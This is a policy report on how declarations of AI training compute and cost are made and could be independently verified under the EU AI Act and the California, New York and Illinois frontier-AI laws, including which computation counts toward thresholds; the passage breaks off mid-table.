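# Thresholds for independent verification of AI training compute and cost declarations

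## What developers declare and why it may need checking

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Regulators use it to identify models that deserve closer oversight, so companies that build large models have to declare how much they used, and sometimes what it cost. In most cases, the developer is the only source for the declared number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, which revoked its executive order on the subject in January 2025. All three relied on self-reported figures, and none had an independent technical way to tell whether a figure was accurate or whether a developer had left out a relevant training run.

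In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and holds that self-reporting does not replace it. But checks take expert time and can expose commercial secrets. No regulator could run them on every model, so somebody has to decide which declarations an outsider must check.

### Training runs, FLOP and dollars

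A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, software repeatedly passes data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. A training run is one planned instance of this process, and for the largest models it uses thousands of specialised chips at once. The biggest run is normally pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a broad range of data. Post-training then improves particular skills or behaviour through further rounds of training, which have historically been much smaller.

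Training an AI model consists mostly of adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip can do each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

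Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the size at which the EU's heavier duties for general-purpose models begin, would occupy about 5,300 of these chips for ten weeks at that rate. In practice it would take longer, because chips do not sustain their peak rate.

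*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that a limit on training runs requires a total in FLOP, which measures the work a customer has done over a period, whereas a rate measures the capacity available at a given moment. If a developer declares only the size of its cluster, nobody can work out the total, because the declaration leaves out the time.

Since chips rent by the hour, compute can be converted into money. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. These historical prices cover only the computing for the final large run, not staff, earlier experiments or post-training. Heim and Koessler also assume that an Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call "rather optimistic". Their estimates also imply that the chips run fast. At that rent, $7 million buys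 about 3.9 million chip-hours, so each H100 would have to sustain roughly 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, around 70% of the peak that Nvidia lists for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

Prices also change over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend held, the compute that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million by late 2026. The conversion is precise enough to distinguish a $5 million run from a $500 million one, but it is not much use for finer distinctions.

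### Why regulators look at compute and cost

Training compute and cost are attractive measures because they are available early and loosely track capability, though neither measures danger. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Ability at practical tasks tends to improve as error falls, but much less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

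Capability is, in turn, only loosely linked to risk, since harm also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still defend using it as a first filter to select models for closer study, but not to decide what developers must do about them.

The case for using compute as a filter rests largely on timing. Capability can be tested only once there is a model, but a developer has to plan its compute before it commits thousands of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will exceed a threshold.

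The cost of a training run also indicates the developer's resources. Few organisations can spend $70 million on a single run, and those that can are also able to pay for safety testing, so a high enough cost threshold exempts universities and small firms. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed FLOP threshold comes to cover smaller and poorer developers, while a fixed dollar threshold exempts ever larger runs.

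### Three thresholds

People use "threshold" to mean different things. An obligation threshold is the size above which a law places safety or transparency duties on a model or its developer. A reporting threshold is the size above which the developer must declare a training run. A verification threshold is the size above which someone independent of the developer must check the declaration.

Suppose a country sets its reporting threshold at 10^24 FLOP, its verification threshold at 5 × 10^24 and its obligation threshold at 10^25. A developer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It had to declare the run, and an outsider now has to check the figure, but the developer has no safety duties.

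The check is worthwhile because the run appears to fall just short of the line. Erben and colleagues note that two accepted ways of estimating the same run, one from the hardware and one from the model's size, can differ by up to a factor of 2. The other method might therefore give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for this run, well over the line, even if the developer was honest. If the country had set the verification threshold at 10^26 FLOP instead, a developer could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, declare it and take on the duties without any outsider having to check the number.

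European law already partly separates reporting from obligations. Erben and colleagues explain that every provider of a general-purpose model must document the compute it used and give the authorities relevant information on request. A provider must notify the Commission based on compute alone only if that compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act sets no corresponding threshold for verification.

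### A low figure or a missing run

Erben and colleagues distinguish under-reporting, where a developer declares a training run but understates its compute, from non-declaration, where the developer does not declare the run at all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for agreements between states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing are as described and, separately, that there are no undeclared ones.

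An auditor needs different evidence for an under-reported run than for an undeclared one. If a run is under-reported, the auditor can check the declaration by estimating the compute again from the chips and hours, from the size of the model and its data, or from the electricity used, and seeing whether the answers agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. If a run is undeclared, there are no figures to recalculate, so the auditor has to find out who controls enough chips to have done such a run and what they were using them for. Auditing a sample of declarations can't reveal these runs, because they have no declaration to sample.

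Some cases fall between a low figure and a missing run. If a developer declares its pre-training but omits a large round of reinforcement learning, its figure is too low, but an auditor would have to look for the omitted work much as if it were a missing run. Erben and colleagues also warn that a developer could split its training across several cloud companies, in which case no single company's records would show the full size.

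A developer can also declare a low figure honestly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference comes from recomputation, which saves memory by repeating some operations during training instead of storing their results. A developer who counts the operations the model mathematically requires and an inspector who counts the operations the chips performed can both be right. The regulator has to specify which count it wants before anyone can call the declaration false.

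### Who gains from a false figure

The most obvious motive for under-reporting compute is to avoid regulatory duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, a provider in the EU must evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer slightly over the threshold could hope to avoid all of these duties by declaring a slightly lower figure. Erben and colleagues have this motive in mind when they discuss under-reporting.

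Low numbers are also good advertising, because a company that claims to have matched a rival's model with a fraction of the compute looks more skilful than the rival. The attention that the Chinese developer DeepSeek received for its cost claims suggests how valuable this publicity can be. Even an accurate figure can mislead when a developer publishes the cost of the final training run and readers take it for the cost of developing the model.

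Work on thresholds focuses less on exaggeration than on understatement, which is reasonable because a developer that inflates its figure may face more duties. But investors and customers can treat compute as a sign of capability for the same reasons regulators do, so a company that is raising money may want to appear to have trained at a larger scale than it did. This motive is inferred from incentives, and it is unclear how often companies act on it.

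Developers may also have a regulatory reason to exaggerate. Erben and colleagues describe, as one option, a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one-tenth of the largest known training runs. In discussing how regulators might review thresholds, they also warn that developers could disclose information strategically to influence the level. Under the one-tenth rule, a developer that declared 10^27 FLOP for a record run of 5 × 10^26 would raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26, and any of its models between those two levels would drop out of scope.

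Because these motives push the same company in opposite directions, a verifier can start by checking whether what a developer tells its regulator about a training run matches what it tells its shareholders. This check won't catch a developer that gives both the same false account, but it takes very little effort.

### What makes a check independent

An independent checker must not depend financially on the result, and must have evidence that does not come from the developer alone. A checker can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

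*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business then has a reason to be lenient. The paper cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities, and a bank denied the top rating by one agency could go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

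Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should still pay for evaluations but no longer choose the evaluator. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. No evaluator would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The proposal concerns evaluations of AI tools, whereas a compute audit produces a single number, but the incentive to favour a paying client applies to both. It may be stronger close to an obligation threshold, where a small adjustment to the number changes the client's legal position.

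Current practice falls short of independent verification of training compute. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed an accord with the White House agreed to themselves hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The auditor's stated task is to monitor model safety, which need not involve counting FLOP.

An auditor who is paid by a neutral party but sees only the developer's spreadsheet can establish little more than that the spreadsheet is consistent. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing several estimates, the method they consider easiest to introduce, would not detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the inputs. Access is therefore part of the definition of an audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which describes rigorous third-party verification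 of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

The most useful outside evidence for a compute figure is probably the billing and usage records of the cloud company that supplied the chips. Erben and colleagues caution that these records are weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer have close ties or belong to the same firm. An auditor would then need access to the hardware, or records from someone with no stake in the developer.

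## What the law requires developers to declare and who may check it

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much compute they used for training. California, New York and Illinois have laws for "frontier" models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but none requires developers to declare the amount. Each developer determines for itself whether its models exceed that threshold. None of the four laws requires an independent check of the compute figure, although the European Commission has powers it could use to conduct one.

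In late November 2026, the main rules were as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size that triggers duties | More than 10^25 FLOP for the heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Compute figure to declare | Yes, in technical documentation and in the notification | None | None, but the regulator may add requirements | None, but the regulator may add to the disclosure form |
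| Who receives declarations | The Commission | The public and the state Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Who may check the compute figure | The Commission or experts it appoints | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named; annual auditors test compliance with safety duties |
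| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for false disclosure information | Same as New York |
| Start | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

### A compute figure for the European Commission

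The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means a compute estimate. Commission guidelines describe acceptable ways of making one. A provider can argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

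Providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP must have documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the model's computational resources, training time and energy consumption. An official could use the time and energy figures to check whether the FLOP figure is plausible, though the developer would supply all three.

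Providers of free and open-source models need not keep this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A company that releases its model openly and puts its compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no duty under these rules to record that figure or provide evidence for it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and further information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can request access to the model and its source code, and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. A provider's duty to notify the Commission depends on its training compute, so a suspicious compute figure seems a fair reason to use these powers.

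However, they are better suited to testing what a model can do. Source code does not record how many chips ran for how long. The Act also directs the Commission's information requests to the model's provider, not to its cloud company, so the Commission would probably have to ask the provider for its cloud bills.

A developer that understates its compute may still face the heavier duties, because the Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can consider the number of parameters, the training data and how many people use the model.

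### Three state laws that rely on self-classification

The law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt a common template, after California and New York. All three states use almost the same definitions. A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

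Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not require a compute figure in developers' transparency reports or disclosure statements. A transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments and file a disclosure statement with their business names, addresses, main owners and contacts. New York will therefore know which companies consider themselves large frontier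 developers, but not how far their models exceed 10^26 operations or how close their other models come to that number.

Small errors in a compute estimate can decide whether these laws apply. Suppose a developer estimates that it trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^26. It would have to notify the European Commission in either case, because both figures are well above the EU threshold of 10^25. In New York, where the threshold is 10^26, it would conclude that the model is not a frontier model and publish nothing about it. The estimate is 18% too low, while Erben and colleagues say that two accepted methods can differ by a factor of 2.

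New York could require developers to disclose a compute figure without passing another law, because the New York State Senate gave the office that administers the RAISE Act the power to decide what the disclosure statement contains and to consider additional reporting requirements. Illinois's emergency management agency has similar control over its own disclosure form.

Some developers may already have the calculation on file. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to prepare a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue and links to New York. The Act does not require one. The memorandum would be an obvious document for an investigator to request, although a developer that wants to hide that it crossed a threshold is unlikely to write an honest one.

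New York is also building institutions that could check developers' declarations. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee the large developers. A research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review safety frameworks. On 17 November 2026 the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). These bodies might acquire the skills to test a compute figure, but their announced tasks don't include doing so.

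California has the most experience, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind the law. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims about risks and safeguards. The report lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how the policy works. It also recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

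The verification that Ziosi and colleagues describe starts with companies the law already covers. It can reveal that a developer's safety tests were weaker than it had promised in its framework. To find a developer that wrongly treated itself as exempt, California would first have to look at companies that have filed nothing, and SB 53 does not give the state a list of their training runs.

California's lawmakers recognized that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could also be dangerous. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

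### What auditors will have to check in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that Kalkar and colleagues want to replace with a common fund.

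The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Illinois General Assembly limited the annual audit to "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 contains the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and truthful statements about catastrophic risk, but does not mention a compute figure. The audit does not directly cover the definition of a frontier model, which is in Section 5, or the disclosure statement, which is in Section 18. The auditor therefore would not have to check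 training compute even if the state added it to the disclosure form.

A thorough auditor might look at compute anyway. Section 10 requires a transparency report for every new frontier model a developer deploys, and an auditor cannot tell whether one is missing without knowing which models took more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer has published reports for two models but not for a third, which it says took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor could reasonably ask for the calculation, and seems to have a broad enough right of access to obtain it. But an auditor who accepted the developer's list of frontier models could probably also find that the developer had "substantially complied".

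A more serious weakness is that the audit misses the developers with the strongest reason to understate their compute. Only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so a company that wrongly puts all its models below 10^26 operations will conclude that it is not a frontier developer and won't hire one. The audit can therefore uncover a misclassified model only at a company that admits to having other models above the threshold.

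Federal law could eventually replace the state audit. The Illinois Act lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard if that standard includes equivalent independent audits. Those audits would have to cover risk assessments and incident reporting but would not have to cover compute.

### The price of a false figure

The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that never notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold faces the same maximum.

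The American rules on false statements are narrower. In both New York and Illinois, a frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not mislead anyone about its compliance with its own safety framework. Neither rule covers statements made reasonably and in good faith. A false FLOP figure is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk, though a prosecutor might argue it is one if the developer uses it to suggest that a model is too small to be dangerous.

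The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have made a false compute figure easier to punish. According to the National Law Review's summary, it prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in any document produced under the Act. The final version no longer requires proof that the developer knew the statement was false, but it covers fewer subjects.

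A developer that hides crossing the compute threshold would more likely be penalized for failing to perform the resulting duties than for lying about compute. The state laws define a frontier model by the compute used to train it, whatever the developer believes or declares. If the New York Attorney General can prove that a large developer trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and published no transparency report for it, the missing report is itself a violation. The Attorney General does not need to show that anyone lied about compute, but must establish the true figure well enough to persuade a court.

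The fines are small compared with the cost of training. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the bill that the Illinois Senate passed sets the same amounts. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $70 million, so the maximum first fine would add less than 1.5% to that cost. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature.

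In New York and Illinois, these civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A young company could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still have less than $500 million in revenue. It would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the main penalty provisions would not apply to it.

The maximum fine of $1 million is low, so a state relying on deterrence would need a good chance of detecting false figures, and it has no routine way to detect them. Large developers won't necessarily cheat, though, because they may well care more about their reputation and their relationship with regulators than about the fine.

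### Auditor bills, a voluntary accord and two executive orders

Two California bills from 2025 deal with who may act as an auditor. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Both bills address the independence and quality of auditors, but in those versions neither required an auditor to test a developer's compute figure.

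The White House accord of September 2026 provides even weaker checks on compute. Signatories hire their own auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, the government cannot fine a signatory for choosing a lenient auditor or giving that auditor a false compute figure.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to giving the US government two sources for the same run. Developers had to report training that used more than 10^26 operations for most models. According to Ansari, the order also required reports from cloud companies that hosted clusters with fast networking and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. An official with both reports could have checked whether the cluster was capable of the run the developer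 declared. The cluster's capacity would have given only an upper limit on the compute used, since it does not show how long the developer used the chips.

Ansari argues that the order showed that compute reporting was practical to administer, but concedes that nobody had tested the reports against developers who were trying to deceive. The claim about administration also deserves some caution, because the Department of Commerce proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government therefore had little time to learn how accurate the figures were.

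Executive Order 14409 instead covers models based on a classified test of their capabilities, so a developer could not take a model out of its scope by declaring a low FLOP figure. But because the test is secret, outsiders cannot work out from published compute figures which models the order covers.

### Whether regulators still depend on self-reporting

In April 2026, Ansari reported that regulators relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical check. He compared three regimes, of which the UK had no compulsory declaration because its AI Security Institute evaluates models by agreement with developers. None of the three regimes could rule out that a developer had avoided the threshold through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), fine-tuning or splitting its training between locations.

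When Ansari published, the EU's rules for general-purpose models were in force, but the Commission could not yet fine a provider for breaking them. It can now demand the calculation behind a figure, appoint independent experts and punish a misleading answer. It still lacks its own technical source of information, such as usage records sent directly by cloud companies or meters built into the chips.

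In the American states, a developer classifies its own models, and the regulator sees only the resulting classification, not a compute figure it could question. The state definitions include the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot lawfully leave out later training when it works out whether it has passed 10^26 operations. But the definitions do not help a regulator notice when a developer has left something out.

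Illinois will require an independent auditor from 2028, something none of the regimes in Ansari's comparison required. The auditor will have access to internal material but no duty to measure compute, so Ansari's finding still holds for technical checks.

The quickest improvement a state could make is probably for New York to add training compute to its disclosure statement, covering each large developer's biggest models above and below the threshold. The figures would still be self-reported, but DIGIT could compare them with other evidence. A developer that filed a false figure and didn't correct it would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, once someone had shown it was wrong.

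## Deciding which computation counts

An auditor can't check a declared compute figure until they and the developer agree on what it includes. Developers do much more computation than the final training run requires. They try out designs and abandon most of them, have other models write training material, repeat some operations to save memory, and sometimes start from a model that another company trained. An auditor who counted all of this could reach almost twice the developer's total even if neither made a mistake.

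The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to "cumulative" computation. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The recital doesn't specify how much of each activity counts.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission confirms in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them.

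Erben and colleagues, who belonged to a pool of experts that advised on the guidelines, propose a narrower test. They would count computation that either directly updates the released model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* leaves more undecided. The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers, so its members have an interest in a rule that is easy to follow.

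| Work | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Operations repeated to save memory | No separate rule | Excluded | Excluded |
| Generating synthetic data | Excluded if other models could use the data | Included unless the data is public | No rule |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Excluded | No rule |
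| Running a teacher model to label data | Included, except for reusable text | Probably included unless the data is public | No rule |
| Post-training | Included | Included | No separate rule |
| Merging models | Included, with shared training counted once | Included | Included if the developer trains the combination further |
| Building on existing models | Largest component only | Included | No rule for a single base model |

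### Abandoned runs and repeated operations

The Forum excludes abandoned versions because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues compare these versions to earlier research, which also helps developers without adding to their compute totals. The exclusion also avoids a practical problem, since one experiment can inform a dozen later models, with no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

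The exclusion is harder to apply when part of an abandoned run survives. If a run fails after 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer restarts it from a copy saved at 2 × 10^24, the work up to that copy shaped the final model's parameters and should count. Only the last 10^24 FLOP were wasted. A developer who excluded the whole attempt as a failed run would understate the total by 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so an auditor needs to know which saved copy each run started from.

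The Frontier Model Forum would also leave out recomputation, because it saves memory without making the model more capable, and the Commission agrees. Erben and colleagues don't discuss it separately, but their formula based on a model's size leaves it out.

The repeated operations come from the forward pass, the part of each training step in which the model makes its prediction. The forward pass accounts for about a third of the operations in ordinary training, so repeating all of it makes the chips perform about a third more operations than the developer has to declare.

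Compute totals also depend on what counts as one operation. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, but all three documents count an operation the same at any precision. Erben and colleagues suggest, however, that the usual estimate could fall by a factor of up to 38 for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They derive that factor from energy use, not from a count of operations. With the full reduction, a model that would otherwise count as 10^25 FLOP would count as about 2.6 × 10^23.

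### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model produced. Unless the data is publicly accessible, the Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including those for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total, because the developer needed all 100 to find those 10.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that could train other models equally well. They point out that an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. They concede that recital 111 supports the opposite position.

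Erben and colleagues' exclusion does not cover data closely tied to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so generation accounted for roughly 99.8% of the computation. They would count all of it, because the moves depended on the system's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different system.

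The Commission's exception for public data lets developers lower their totals. A developer could use 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a dataset, publish it, and leave that compute out. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense for text a developer found online, but not for text it generated itself. But publishing the dataset would give competitors access to it, which should deter most developers, though perhaps not those that already release their models openly.

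### Teacher models

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model, which may write ordinary text or supply soft labels (its probabilities for every possible next word). The Commission and Erben et al. both exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Erben et al. count the compute used to produce soft labels, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to cover it too.

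Labelling can take more compute than training the student. Under the usual approximation, a model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token (a word or part of a word) and about six to learn from it. If a teacher ten times the student's size labels all the training data, it performs 20 operations for every six the student performs. A student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would need another 10^25 FLOP of labelling.

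A developer that pays for access to another company's teacher model may not know how large it is. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers will struggle to measure compute on hardware they can't inspect. They also see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's training carries over to its student, which is a good reason not to add all of the teacher's compute to the student's total. But excluding that compute means a student with a very powerful teacher can have the same declared compute as a model trained without one.

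The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's training compute toward a distilled model's total, so a small version is still a general-purpose model if the larger one was. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, which exempts the parent model's training compute.

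The two may be compatible if a model can inherit another model's legal status without its FLOP count. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation when explaining why it defines "model" so broadly. A provider's distilled version of its own model might therefore carry the same duties as the original. That reasoning would not apply to a student model trained on another company's teacher model.

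### Post-training and safety work

Post-training used to add little to total training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90–99% of that total when the EU drafted the AI Act. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems, they put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget.

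Much of the newer post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers, another program scores them, and the software adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to generate the answers as well as the computation used to adjust the model, because the answers depend on the model's current state. The Commission's general rule also counts both.

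A separate reward model often does the scoring, and the Commission excludes the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues would also exclude that compute if the reward model stays fixed, but would count the operations it performs while scoring. They would count the training of both the reward model and the model it scores if the two improve each other during training.

Post-training can also push a model over the threshold after its release. The Commission expects a provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 FLOP to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold after another 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The Frontier Model Forum wants lighter reporting for models above a threshold. A developer that makes several versions of one base model would report only the best version every six months or so.

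Some post-training is meant to make a model safer, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons. If this training counts, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to do less of it. Erben and colleagues still oppose an exemption, because the same training can make a model more capable and the two effects are often hard to separate. An exemption would also tempt developers to describe ordinary fine-tuning as safety work.

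Counting safety training probably adds little to a developer's compute total, at least for the methods whose compute is public. One stage of training for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI, used pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues calculate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the model Tülu was built on. Counting it would change a developer's legal position only if the total were already almost exactly at the threshold.

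An exemption for testing is easier to justify. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, as long as the work is purely diagnostic. If a developer later trains the model on the test transcripts, the compute that produced them should arguably count.

### Merged and borrowed models

Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. If a developer trained a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then trained three specialised versions with another 10^24 FLOP each and averaged them, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the three rounds of specialised training, for a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission likewise includes the compute used to train the combined parameters. The Frontier Model Forum treats separately trained models as one model if the developer combines them and trains the result further, but its position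 on a simple average is unclear.

The rules diverge more when a developer builds a large model out of existing ones. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, joined in a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its component networks for each input. They would have the developer declare only the largest component's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because the combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule counts the training of any existing parameters a developer integrates, so the total would be 10^26 FLOP. The sum seems the better figure to ask for, provided the developer lists the components, since a regulator can then find the largest one.

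The Commission's rule also means that a company starting from somebody else's model must include the compute that went into that model. The company may have no way to find out how much that was. As the previous section explained, the developer of an open model below 10^25 FLOP may not have to document its compute.

It can also be unclear who has to declare the combined total. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If a second company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to an open model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. The second company would not meet the one-third test, and the first company's own training stayed below the threshold.

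### One project with two totals

The following hypothetical project shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Figures are in 10^24 FLOP. The synthetic data is private but could be used to train other models.

| Work | Performed by the chips | Counted under Erben and colleagues' rule | Counted under the Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, without repeats | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Operations repeated to save memory | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
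| Abandoned branch | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Generating synthetic data, including rejects | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
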